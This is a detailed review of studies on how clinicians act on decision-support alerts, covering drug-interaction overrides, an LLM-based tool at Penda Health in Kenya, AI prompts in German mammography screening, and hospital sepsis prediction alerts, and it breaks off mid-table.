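In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, the reasons prescribers most often recorded for overriding alerts were "will monitor" and "patients have tolerated before". In *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023), doctors at a hospital in Medina overrode 92% of interaction alerts. They chose "will monitor as recommended" for 33% of the overrides and "will adjust the dose as recommended" for 27%. In Boston, 51% of the reasons given for overriding allergy alerts were that the patient had already tolerated the drug.

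A doctor who says that the patient has tolerated the drug is calling the alert irrelevant to that patient, while one who chooses "will monitor" acknowledges a risk and proposes to manage it without changing the order. Many "will monitor" overrides would be good practice if the monitoring took place, but the Boston records showed that it often doesn't.

Other override reasons are criticisms of the alert itself. Wright, McEvoy and colleagues, in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, found many reasons describing the alert as inaccurate. *Designing and evaluating contextualized drug–drug interaction algorithms* reports that "not clinically significant" was the second most common reason across the ten sites that Wright and colleagues studied. In some reasons, the prescriber deferred to another person, even though other staff often can't see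 what the prescriber entered.

Prescribers may also choose a reason just to close the alert. Doctors in Alabama told Masud and colleagues informally that they often expect a false alarm and pick a meaningless reason, such as the default. The most common reason there, at 43%, was "Interaction noted, will take precautions". In Boston, 31% of the reasons for overriding allergy alerts fell under "other", including entries such as a single letter. The recorded reasons suggest that many alerts are irrelevant, but they are weak evidence of what prescribers were thinking.

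### Do prescribers neglect warnings, or are the warnings irrelevant?

Prescribers probably override more alerts because the warnings are irrelevant than out of neglect. The clearest example is the Leuven study, in which doctors overrode 88% of 38,409 "very severe" interaction alerts. Half of all the alerts were about two blood thinners, usually because a doctor was replacing one with the other. Because the software used a seven-day window, it treated the old drug and the new one as a combination even if the patient never took them together. Pharmacists reviewed 8,159 overrides of this alert and found that the patient was on both drugs in 88 cases (1.1%).

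Studies in intensive care also support the view that many overridden alerts are irrelevant. PSNet's *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (2017) summarises a study of more than 47,000 overridden alerts, in which the vast majority of overrides were appropriate and the researchers identified seven adverse drug events. PSNet's *Evaluation of harm associated with high dose-range clinical decision support overrides* reports that reviewers judged almost 90% of high-dose alert overrides appropriate. Insulin was the drug most often involved.

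However, high approval rates don't show that prescribers considered the alerts. If 97% of alerts are irrelevant, a doctor who dismisses all of them unread will be right 97% of the time. A better test is whether prescribers override relevant alerts less often than irrelevant ones.

In Boston, override rates varied with the drug ordered and the patient's history. For patients with a recorded allergy to Percocet, which combines the opioid oxycodone with paracetamol, prescribers overrode 37% of alerts when they ordered the same combination and 95% when they ordered hydromorphone, a different opioid. Among the painkiller alerts, doctors overrode 60% for patients who had taken such a painkiller before, and the study's totals imply a rate of about 4% for everyone else. These doctors were evidently reading the alerts, or at least knew which ones mattered.

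In Alabama, prescribers overrode allergy alerts at almost the same rate whether or not the alerts were likely to be relevant. The hospital had already given the patient the drug in 70% of cases, usually after someone had recorded the allergy, so most of the alerts were probably false alarms. Prescribers overrode 98.9% of the alerts for those patients and 98.8% of the alerts for patients with no record of having had the drug. They also overrode 98.5% of alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions. Some patients with no record may have taken the drug safely elsewhere, but it is hard to believe that so few alerts were relevant. Masud and colleagues raise the possibility that the overrides had become automatic.

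The share of overrides that reflect neglect rather than irrelevant alerts also depends on the type of alert. The ranges below come from the individual studies that Poly and colleagues list.

| Type of alert | Share of alerts overridden | Share of overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–91% | 83–100% |
| Duplicate drug | 29–96% | 82–98% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Drug interaction | 56–96% | 0–84% |
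| Kidney function | 74–97% | 12–88% |
| Patient's age | 2–87% | 14–57% |

Reviewers approved most overrides of allergy and duplicate-drug alerts in every study that assessed them, which suggests that these warnings were often irrelevant. Kidney and age alerts provide the best evidence that prescribers neglect warnings they should follow. In Nanji's study, according to Becker's Hospital Review, reviewers approved only 2.2% of kidney-related overrides and 26.4% of age-related ones. High override rates are not inevitable, since prescribers in the intensive-care study with the lowest rate overrode only 2.3% of age alerts, though reviewers approved only one in seven of those overrides.

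The interaction figures vary too much to support either reading alone. The 0% seems to come from a study of overrides that prescribers had attributed to an inaccurate warning, which are not typical. The Boston primary care study is more informative because many false alarms had already been removed from its rules. Even there, for 37 of the 62 prescribers, at least three of the eight overrides sampled were inappropriate, including some for drug combinations that risked a sharp fall in blood pressure. Slight and colleagues had chosen the prescribers with the highest override rates, so this shows that neglect happens but not how common it is.

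Neglect can be dangerous even when it accounts for few overrides. CRICO reports six times as much drug harm with inappropriate overrides as with appropriate ones. The Leuven pharmacists advised doctors to change the prescription after 453 overrides, and the doctors accepted about four-fifths of that advice. In those cases the doctor had typed a reason and entered a password to dismiss a warning about the same two drugs, then agreed to change the prescription when a pharmacist raised it.

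## Did clinicians in Kenya act on a language model's mandatory alerts?

Clinicians at Penda Health acted on some of AI Consult's red alerts but left many unresolved, although the software required them to acknowledge each one. In the first month, they ended almost as many visits with a red alert unresolved as colleagues who saw no alerts. This happened much less often after Penda fixed faults in the software and began coaching clinicians. In a later randomised trial, which added no incentives or enforcement, clinicians fully followed the advice in about one in five red alerts.

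Most of these clinicians are clinical officers, who train for three years, spend a year as supervised interns, and then diagnose and prescribe on their own. In NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, clinical officer Vyonne Njeri says her team may see five or six patients an hour, often without a specialist to consult.

### Advice on request

Penda introduced the first, voluntary version of AI Consult in February 2024. Clinicians could ask it for outputs such as a long commentary on the whole case, a one-paragraph summary or a treatment plan. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) reports that clinicians at Penda's 16 clinics used the tool in 56,050 of 258,106 episodes of care (21.7%) over eight months. The rate rose from 4% to 47% during that time.

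Use of the tool varied between clinics. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) report in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* that in September 2024 clinicians used it in 81% of consultations at one clinic and 41% at another.

Korom and colleagues report a higher figure for this version, about 60%, probably because they used a different denominator. In their later study, they excluded a third of all visits based on visit type. Clinicians write few notes in many of these visits, such as requests for over-the-counter medicines. Removing a third of the 2024 visits in the same way would raise the final rate from 47% to about 70%, so 60% for the last few months is believable.

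Obong'o and colleagues also interviewed staff about when they used the tool. Eighteen described using it for many tasks, six used it only for complex or ambiguous cases, and ten used it occasionally, often to confirm a decision they had already made. Some complained that the network was slow, or that the tool recommended drugs that weren't available in Kenya. The tool also misidentified a local cough syrup as an antibiotic.

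Using the tool only for hard cases is a sensible way to save time, but it defeats part of the tool's purpose, because a clinician who is confidently wrong sees no reason to press the button. Obong'o and colleagues therefore recommended looking for alternatives to a tool that runs only on request, and Penda's second version was such an alternative.

### Advice that changed nothing

Clinicians who pressed the button often made no visible change to the patient's care. For a safety review by Agweyu and colleagues, a panel of Kenyan doctors examined 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 in which a clinician had requested the long commentary. The panel compared the clinician's notes from before the advice with the final version. The clinician made no change in response to the tool in 917 visits (62%), minor changes in 24% and major changes in 13%.

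One of the major changes concerned a child with a cough and abdominal pain. The clinician's first notes contained no bowel diagnosis. After the tool flagged the child's long history of soiling and possible constipation, the clinician examined the child, added the diagnosis and prescribed laxatives and a toilet routine.

Leaving the notes unchanged was often reasonable, since the panel found no safety risk in more than half of the visits. It is more worrying that clinicians went ahead with a plan the panel considered potentially harmful in 420 visits. In 362 of these, a quarter of all the visits reviewed, the tool had given helpful guidance that the clinician didn't use.

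Obong'o and colleagues found that clinicians rated 31% of the tool's responses, and 99.5% of those ratings were thumbs-up. Judging by these ratings, dislike of the advice doesn't seem to explain why clinicians ignored it. A clinician may like the advice, or like being told that the plan was fine, without changing the plan.

The panel judged that 115 responses (7.8%) contained a potentially harmful recommendation, and that clinicians adopted all or part of it in 67 of those cases (58%). Follow-up found no patient harmed as a result. Clinicians used the tool's advice to reduce a risk in 118 visits, which Agweyu and colleagues put at 22% of the cases where it offered beneficial advice. They conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful guidance than on good guidance.

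This comparison is probably unfair, which makes the gap less alarming. The researchers re-examined the 37 most serious cases and found that most involved omissions, such as the model endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. A clinician can "adopt" that kind of advice by doing nothing, whereas good advice about a risky plan usually requires a change, and these clinicians changed little. At least part of the gap may therefore come from a general habit of leaving notes unchanged.

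The panel was also stricter than Penda's quality team, which found no unsafe advice in an internal audit of 100 cases from the same version, according to Korom and colleagues. If 7.8% of responses were harmful, a random sample of 100 would have only about a 1 in 3,000 chance of containing none. The two groups must have applied different standards or reviewed different kinds of response.

### Rebuilding the alert

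In January 2025, Penda launched the second version, which ran checks automatically and required clinicians to acknowledge red alerts. Korom and colleagues describe several problems that Penda had to solve before those acknowledgements could mean much.

Penda first tried checking the notes when the clinician sent the patient to another room, such as the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back, so Penda moved the checks earlier, to when the clinician leaves a field in the notes.

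Clinicians could also get caught in a loop of red alerts. An alert about one part of the notes could appear while the clinician was typing the next part. The software treated acknowledging the alert as leaving the field, so it sent the unfinished notes to the model, which could return another red alert. Penda's engineers changed the triggers so that acknowledging an alert no longer set off a check.

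Penda set the severity thresholds mostly by rewriting the model's instructions and adding examples. Missing vital signs still triggered a red alert, because clinicians need them to choose tests and make a diagnosis. Penda made the alerts more lenient about gaps in the patient's history. Flagging those gaps was not unreasonable, but filling them all would have required clinicians to take notes in a very different way. Penda also added the green tick at this stage, because clinicians had been waiting to see whether an alert was coming.

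More faults appeared once clinicians began using the tool with patients on 30 January. OpenAI reports that the tool triggered inconsistently and flagged missing blood pressure readings for children, which Penda doesn't routinely take. Replies also slowed when many clinics sent requests at once. After Penda rewrote the code, replies took less than three seconds on average.

Some clinicians wrote up their notes late, when the patient might already have collected the medicine, so the warning came after the decision it was meant to influence. The software could not fix this delay, so Penda coached them to write notes during the visit and wait for the tool's response before taking the next step. Korom and colleagues call this a major change in working habits for some clinicians.

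### The left-in-red rate

Penda gave the second version to 57 clinicians at 15 clinics and ran it in shadow mode for 49 others. The study reports 39,849 visits between 30 January and 18 April 2025, but the two groups add up to 39,579. The larger total seems to come from two swapped digits. February was an induction period, with training but no organised effort to increase use of the tool.

Penda's managers could learn little from acknowledgements alone, so they tracked the left-in-red rate, the share of visits in which the tool's last output in any category was still red. When a clinician changes the notes after an alert, the model checks them again, and the result usually turns yellow or green if the problem is gone.

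At the start, the left-in-red rate was 35–40% in both groups, so the red alerts were making little or no difference. Penda's staff reviewed the alerts, found them generally good, and concluded that clinicians were often not following good advice. OpenAI says that clinicians ignored red alerts because they did not know how important the alerts were.

The study was an imperfect test of compulsory acknowledgement because in the early weeks the alerts did not appear reliably and Penda was not yet recording acknowledgements. Korom and colleagues say a high rate could mean that clinicians did not see the alerts, did not read them, or read them and decided against the advice.

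In March, Penda began what it calls active deployment. Managers and respected colleagues at each clinic explained the tool, coached people individually, and presented real cases in which acting on a red alert had improved a patient's care. Penda also told each clinician their left-in-red rate and which tenth of their peers they fell in. Many were surprised by how they compared.

The left-in-red rate then fell to 20% among clinicians who saw the alerts and stayed at 40% in the shadow group. A more lenient threshold can't explain the gap, because Penda ran the tool for both groups and the change would have lowered both rates. The coaching is a plausible explanation, but so are the software repairs Penda had made shortly before, and the study cannot separate their effects.

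Clinicians who saw the alerts also began to trigger fewer red ones. The share of visits in which the model's first output was red in at least one category fell from 45% to 35% in their group, but stayed at 45–50% in the shadow group. Several clinicians described AI Consult as a learning tool, though some of what they learned may have been how to write notes that the model would accept.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how often clinicians resolved a red alert once it had appeared.

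| Group at the end of the study | Visits that started red | Visits left in red | Left in red as a share of started red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw the alerts | 35% | 20% | 57% |
| Shadow mode | 45–50% | 40% | 80–89% |

The last column is an upper limit on the share of visits that started red and stayed red, because some visits may have turned red only later. Even so, it suggests that clinicians may have left around half of the visits that started red unresolved after weeks of coaching. It also suggests that roughly half of the 20-point gap between the groups came from visits that never started red, and the rest from clinicians responding to alerts.

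Clinicians differed widely. Those at the 10th percentile, already among the best, went from leaving 20% of visits in red to leaving none. Clinicians in the middle of the range also improved considerably. At the 90th percentile, among those who left the most visits in red, the rate rose again towards the end of the study. Korom and colleagues suggest that these clinicians were generally disengaged. If so, compulsory pop-ups and being ranked against colleagues were not enough to engage them.

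### Clearing a red alert without changing the care

The left-in-red rate is a limited measure because the model has access only to the record. A clinician can clear a red alert by examining the patient again and recording the result, or by recording a result without doing the examination. The study did not compare the notes with what happened during the visits. Clinicians also had a reason to clear alerts once managers started ranking clinicians by the rate.

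A lower rate of alerts left in red isn't always better. One clinician complained that the tool gave a red result for prescribing injections even when the notes explained that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. Another said the tool called a treatment incomplete if it was a single immediate dose. Clinicians would have been right to leave those alerts in red, and editing the notes to clear them would have lowered the rate without improving care.

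Still, the colours were somewhat related to the quality of care. Korom and colleagues had independent physicians grade a sample of the visits without knowing about AI Consult. The physicians found diagnostic errors in 46% of visits where the diagnosis alert was left red, 35% of those left yellow and 21% of those left green. For treatment, the figures were 68%, 54% and 34%. For the choice of tests, the error rate was about 30% whatever the colour, so turning one of those alerts green may achieve very little. Like the model, the physicians worked from the notes, so a misleading edit could have affected their grades as well as the colours.

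### Alerts that went unheeded

Penda's staff can file a report when a patient comes to harm or nearly does. They filed 12 during the study, seven about patients whose clinicians had AI Consult and five about patients in the shadow group. Reviewers found no case in which the tool's advice had caused harm.

In three of the seven reports from the group with AI Consult, the tool had issued a red or yellow alert that would probably have prevented or reduced the harm if the clinician had seen and acted on it. One of these patients, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, died. The tool had issued several red alerts that recommended reassessing the child's breathing and giving oxygen. The death happened early in the induction period, so nobody can tell whether the clinician ignored the alerts or never saw them.

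In three reports from the shadow group, a visible alert might have prevented the lapse. One concerned a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, who died. The tool had recommended a closer examination of the heart and lungs, but the clinician was not shown the recommendation. Twelve reports are too few to compare the two groups.

In three other reports from the group with the tool, AI Consult missed the problem, so following every alert would not have helped those patients. For example, it did not flag a drug that is unsafe in the first three months of pregnancy.

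### Did clinicians make fewer errors?

The physicians graded 5,666 visits. In March and April, they found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, in relative terms, among clinicians with AI Consult than among those without it. In February, when the two groups had similar left-in-red rates, the reductions were only 6% and 4%, and both could have been due to chance. We would expect this pattern if the tool helped only when clinicians acted on it. But the margins of error overlap, so the evidence for a change between the two periods is fairly weak.

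The median visit took 16.4 minutes for clinicians with the tool and 13.0 minutes for those without it. The difference was larger in visits where the model ran many checks.

OpenAI, which sells the model behind AI Consult, paid for this study. Its employees co-wrote the paper with Penda's staff, helped analyse the data and selected the physicians who graded the visits. Those physicians didn't know which clinicians had the tool, which limits how much anyone's hopes for the result could have affected the grades. The grades still had limited reliability, because two physicians grading the same visit agreed on whether there was a treatment error only modestly more often than chance (kappa 0.22).

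The physicians also judged the visits strictly, and the published results imply that they found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool. UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick*, a commentary on the study, warns that this high starting rate and an unusual way of measuring diagnostic errors may have inflated the reported benefit. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had AI Consult reported not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a small difference that could easily be due to chance.

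### One thousand red alerts in a randomised trial

The best evidence on how clinicians respond to individual red alerts comes from a trial reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026). The trial ran from April to July 2025 and randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to use AI Consult and 51 to work without it. The Gates Foundation funded it. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in designing, analysing or reporting the trial. Two authors work for Penda and hold stock options in it.

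A panel of six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They rated the advice definitely safe and appropriate in 49.4% of cases and mostly so in another 42.4%. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered only 28.4% of the clinicians' decisions justified.

Clinicians at least partly followed 77% of the alerts, nearly all of which gave acceptable advice, yet they were wrong 72% of the time. The trial's flow diagram, which tracks each alert from the advice to the clinician's response to the panel's verdict, explains most of this apparent mismatch.

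| Clinician's response | Alerts | Justified | Not justified | Share justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice fully | 195 | 180 | 15 | 92% |
| Followed it partly | 573 | 86 | 487 | 15% |
| Did not follow it | 232 | 18 | 214 | 8% |
| All | 1,000 | 284 | 716 | 28% |

The panel judged 716 decisions unjustified, and in 487 of them the clinician had followed some of the tool's recommendations. If the panel had accepted all 487, the share of justified decisions would have been 77% instead of 28%. The 28% figure therefore depends heavily on whether partial following counts as justified.

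The 573 cases in which clinicians partly followed the advice probably include very different decisions. A red alert can include several recommendations, and the clinician may follow the important one and skip the rest, or the reverse. The clinician in OpenAI's anaemia example, who apparently skipped the suggested tests, would presumably count as having partly followed the advice. Agweyu and colleagues do not divide these cases by how much of the advice the clinician followed or how much the skipped part mattered.

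The panel approved 8% of refusals, a much lower share than most reviewers of drug alerts have approved. In several hospital studies, reviewers approved more than 80% of overrides of allergy alerts. Part of this difference is to be expected, because many allergy alerts are false alarms, while most of AI Consult's red alerts seem to have identified something that needed attention.

But safe and appropriate advice is not always necessary. Njeri told NPR that she finds the tool's recommendations helpful about half the time and that the others are rarely wrong. A busy clinician could reasonably skip a recommendation that is correct but unhelpful. The panel seems to have rarely accepted that reason, if clinicians gave it at all.

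The panel also appears to have judged more than whether clinicians were right to reject the advice. Clinicians rejected 26 pieces of advice that the panel had rated neutral or unsafe, but the panel approved only 18 rejections overall, so it did not approve at least eight of those 26. Perhaps the clinicians in those cases were right to reject the advice, but their own plans were wrong too.

Clinicians showed some ability to recognise bad advice. They rejected outright 17 of the 42 unsafe recommendations (40%), compared with 206 of the 918 that the panel rated safe (22%), but they fully followed about a fifth of each. The apparent preference for harmful advice in the review of version 1 did not recur in the trial. The percentages for unsafe recommendations are imprecise because there were only 42.

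None of these figures shows how much the alerts changed what clinicians did, because the trial switched AI Consult off for the control group and so had no alerts hidden from clinicians to compare against. In the earlier study, some visits in the shadow group turned from red to another colour without any visible alert, so clinicians in the trial would probably have done some of what the tool advised anyway.

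### Did patients do better?

The trial's main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not.

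After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). A ratio below 1 favours the tool, whereas the raw percentages favoured care without it. One likely reason for the difference is that the groups were unevenly spread across the clinics, which can make the raw totals misleading if some clinics have more treatment failures than others. At the busiest clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with AI Consult and 401 saw one without it, while at the next busiest, more patients saw a clinician without it. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool, but the confidence interval for the overall result includes 1, so the trial did not establish any benefit.

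The notes clearly improved. In the 2,000 visits the panel reviewed, clinicians with the tool had about 1.7 times the odds of a better rating for their diagnosis, their treatment plan and the completeness of their notes. They didn't do measurably better on several specific tasks that the trial tracked separately, including using antibiotics correctly, diagnosing high blood pressure and detecting malnutrition in children. The median visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups, so the extra time recorded in the first study had largely disappeared. Clinicians may have become quicker at using the advice, or they may have been spending less effort on it.

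Agweyu and colleagues say that the trial measured the tool under routine conditions, without added incentives or enforcement, and that uneven use may have weakened its effect on patients. This is a fair point, because the alerts achieved little in February 2025, before Penda began coaching. But a stricter rule might not have helped. Penda's earlier improvement came with better software, coaching and feedback, and nobody has tested AI Consult with a hard stop.

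The conditions weren't entirely routine, either. Penda already ran regular audits and peer review, and the trial began four days after the earlier study ended. Unless the researchers kept clinicians in their old groups, some of the control group had used AI Consult the week before and may have remembered what they had learned from it, which would make the tool look less effective than it was.

The trial was also too small to detect the effect the tool was likely to have. The researchers planned it to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, a surprisingly large effect for a tool whose advice clinicians could ignore. They estimated five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

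Even a trial of that size could miss some benefits if it followed patients for only 14 days. Njeri described a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose who she thought had a cold. Because his heart rate was high, AI Consult showed a yellow alert, which she could have left unopened, with advice to check his heart. She listened, heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. If she had sent him home, he might well have recovered from the cold within two weeks and been counted as a treatment success.

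## How do hospital and screening staff respond to machine-learning alerts?

Response rates vary widely between machine-learning alerts. In German breast screening, radiologists accepted 48% of the prompts to reconsider a scan. Clinicians at five US hospitals responded to 89% of the alerts from one sepsis tool, mostly by dismissing them, while staff at Yale acknowledged only 13% of the alerts from another. Patients whose alerts clinicians confirmed quickly were less likely to die, but this doesn't establish that quick confirmation saved them.

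### A second look at mammograms

In Germany's screening programme, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms independently. If either sees something suspicious, a consensus conference decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports what happened when 12 sites added an AI system from Vara. The study, called PRAIM, covered 461,818 women between July 2021 and February 2023.

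Vara's software tags a scan as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist if its model rates cancer as very unlikely. For scans the model scores as highly suspicious, the software has a "safety net". The radiologist first reads the scan without help. If the radiologist marks it as unsuspicious, an alert outlines the suspicious area. The alert is a soft stop because the radiologist must respond to the suggestion but can reject it.

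At least one radiologist used the software for 260,739 of the women. The table follows the safety net through those examinations.

| Stage | Examinations | Share of the stage before |
|---|---|---|
| Model scored the scan as highly suspicious | 3,959 | – |
| Prompt appeared | 2,233 | 56% |
| Radiologist accepted it | 1,077 | 48% |
| Conference recalled the woman | 541 | 50% |
| Doctors diagnosed cancer | 204 | 38% |

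In 1,726 examinations, the model's score was high but no prompt appeared, presumably because the radiologist had already marked the scan as suspicious. Dividing acceptances by all 3,959 examinations would give a rate of 27%, but this would count radiologists who already agreed with the model as having ignored it.

There were about nine cancers for every 100 prompts shown. Of the women recalled after an accepted prompt, 38% had cancer, compared with 14.5% of all recalled women in the AI group. Radiologists therefore had good reason to take the prompts seriously, and they seem to have done so. The median reading time was 99 seconds for safety-net examinations and 30 seconds for those the model left unclassified, though some of the extra time may reflect harder scans.

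Eisemann and colleagues write that the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. That may be slightly overstated, because in many examinations only one radiologist used the software, and the other could have spotted the same cancer unaided. But the overall results are consistent with an effect of about this size. After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it. That is a difference of about 260 cancers in the AI group, with an uncertainty range of roughly 80 to 440.

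Radiologists rejected 1,156 prompts, and the study's data could not show whether those rejections were correct. A rejection might have spared a healthy woman a recall or left a cancer undetected. Eisemann and colleagues planned to check after two to three years, when some missed cancers would have been found. Accepting a prompt can also do harm. Of the 204 cancers, 61 were ductal carcinoma in situ (abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts), some of which would never have become dangerous.

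### Switching the software off for difficult scans

Radiologists could decide for each scan whether to use Vara's software. At least one of the two radiologists reading each scan used it in 56% of examinations, which works out to about 40% of individual readings.

Some radiologists used the software to read the scans tagged "normal", then switched to their old viewer for the rest. They switched because Vara's viewer could not enlarge all four images at once for much of the study, and because consensus conferences ran more smoothly when everyone had made their notes in the same program. As a result, they used the software on the scans where it could help least, and they could not receive a safety-net prompt on the others.

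The model rated another 3,140 scans as highly suspicious in examinations where neither radiologist used the software. If prompts had led to cancer diagnoses at the same rate in these examinations, radiologists would have found about 160 more cancers. This is a rough estimate, since radiologists who avoided the software might also have rejected more of its suggestions.

The switching also undermined the planned comparison by leaving a disproportionate share of suspicious scans in the group without AI. Eisemann and colleagues had to adopt a new analysis, which gave most weight to scans about equally likely to end up in either group. This adjustment roughly doubled the estimated benefit, from 0.5 to 1.0 extra cancers per 1,000 women. A test with a made-up intervention found almost no effect, as it should if the adjustment works. Some of the paper's authors are Vara staff.

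The "normal" tag creates a risk of automation bias, like AI Consult's green tick. Among scans with this tag, radiologists found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 in the AI group and 2.3 per 10,000 in the other group. We would expect this difference if some radiologists relied too much on the tag, but there were only 45 such cancers, and different radiologists read the two sets of scans. Radiologists in both groups also sent about 5% of tagged scans to the conference, which is some evidence that those in the AI group were still examining them.

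More recent mammography studies do not provide a second acceptance rate to compare with PRAIM's. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) describes a live test of Google's system at 12 UK National Health Service sites, but the system's output did not influence care.

Its developers still had to reset the thresholds because the live cases differed from the earlier ones. At the US institution in *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* (2026), radiologists received the AI's output as non-binding advice and had no formal procedure for settling disagreements.

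### Sepsis alerts at Johns Hopkins

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Patients are more likely to survive if they get antibiotics early, so many hospitals use software that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis from vital signs, laboratory results and other records.

Johns Hopkins introduced a machine-learning tool for sepsis alerts, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), at five hospitals from April 2018. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* describes a hospital where TREWS replaced a pop-up that appeared whenever a patient met fixed criteria. TREWS puts an icon in the patient list without interrupting clinicians. A clinician who clicks the icon sees the reasons for the alert and the state of the patient's treatment. A prompt then appears for the clinician to enter whether they believe the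 patient has sepsis, but they can carry on working without answering.

TREWS flagged 31,591 hospital visits up to March 2020. Clinicians entered an answer within an hour for 53% of them, within three hours for 73%, and eventually for 89%. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they answered and dismissed the rest.

Most of the dismissals were probably right. The researchers later used the records to identify which patients had sepsis, and their figures imply that about half of the confirmed alerts were for patients who had it, compared with about one in eight of the dismissed alerts. This comparison somewhat overstates the clinicians' accuracy, because the researchers' definition of sepsis relied partly on orders that indicate a suspected infection, and clinicians who confirm an alert are more likely to place those orders.

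Clinicians also dismissed 29% of the alerts they answered for patients with sepsis. They did so more often when the patient lacked the usual symptoms, which is when a warning could be most useful. Some of these dismissals may have been correct at the time, since clinicians were judging whether the patient already had sepsis, and some patients could have developed it later.

Clinicians answered 89% of the alerts, a high rate for alerts they could ignore. About a quarter of the flagged visits involved sepsis, so clinicians had reason to think an alert might matter. Experience with the tool may also have helped. Clinicians who had recently answered an alert were 22% more likely to answer the next one within three hours, but this could also be because clinicians who like the tool tend to answer its alerts promptly.

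### Sepsis alerts for nurses in San Diego

*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) examines COMPOSER, a sepsis prediction model that two emergency departments in San Diego began using in December 2022. Its alert appears when a nurse opens the patient's chart. The nurse can answer that there is no suspected infection, that treatment or tests for sepsis are already under way, or that they will notify a doctor immediately.

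Nurses left only 5.9% of COMPOSER's alerts unanswered when they exited the chart. They said they would notify a doctor in about 55% of cases, and their answers changed little over five months. These results are only weak evidence that COMPOSER avoids alert fatigue, because the average nurse received fewer than two alerts a month.

The answer records only an intention, like the Boston prescribers' promises to monitor. A nurse in a busy emergency department could still fail to reach a doctor. COMPOSER's designers made this less likely by letting nurses message the doctor from inside the alert.

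### Newer sepsis tools

The most widely used tools come from Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the second version of its sepsis model in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Epic says 731 hospitals were using it in August 2025. The researchers analysed 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, with the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases. Between 13% and 26% of the patients above the threshold had or developed sepsis.

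The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, so there could be many more alerts than patients. If a hospital responded to every high score, staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. Hospitals can silence repeat alerts for several hours, which reduces interruptions but does not make the remaining alerts more accurate. Wong and colleagues did not measure how staff responded or whether fewer patients died.

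According to AgileMD's *Sepsis Alliance Webinar Recap*, an Epic alert at Yale fired more than 140,000 times in the first ten months of 2023, and staff acknowledged 13% of the alerts. With a later tool, eCART, nurses completed a sepsis screen or recorded how worried they were for over 90% of patients with raised scores.

AgileMD supplies eCART, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison. The 13% is also a share of alerts, while the 90% is a share of patients, so repeated alerts could produce much of the gap. Mirugwe (2026), in *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, attributes the 13% to alert fatigue and workload as much as to the model's failings.

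Some developers are trying to give staff fewer doubtful alerts. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes a successor to COMPOSER in San Diego that sends uncertain cases to a language model, which checks for 19 conditions, including heart failure and other illnesses that can look like sepsis.

Alerts can also go directly to a response team instead of relying on staff to pass them on. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, summarises a study by Nahass and colleagues of an alert that automatically calls the hospital's rapid response team when a patient's condition is getting worse. The alert was associated with more team callouts and fewer inpatient deaths, though it may not have caused the fall in deaths, and it was not specific to sepsis.

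### Does a quick response save lives?

The TREWS researchers followed 6,877 patients with sepsis who had not yet received antibiotics when the alert came. If a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, the patient's adjusted risk of dying in hospital was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1), a relative reduction of 18.7%, according to *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a 2026 review.

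*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical Data* (2026) suggests from such results that the benefit may depend on timely confirmation and what staff do next, not on the alert alone. This is plausible, since an alert that nobody reads can't help a patient. Confirmed alerts were also associated with antibiotic orders almost two hours sooner, but a clinician who confirms an alert believes the patient has sepsis and would probably order antibiotics for that reason, with or without the software.

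Staff may also respond faster to patients who are easier to treat. Suppose 1,000 patients have sepsis, and half have typical signs. Suppose also that 10% of patients with typical signs and 25% of those with unusual signs die, however quickly anyone answers the alert, and that clinicians confirm 80% of the typical cases within three hours but only 40% of the unusual ones.

| Response | Deaths, typical signs | Deaths, unusual signs | All deaths |
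|---|---|---|---|
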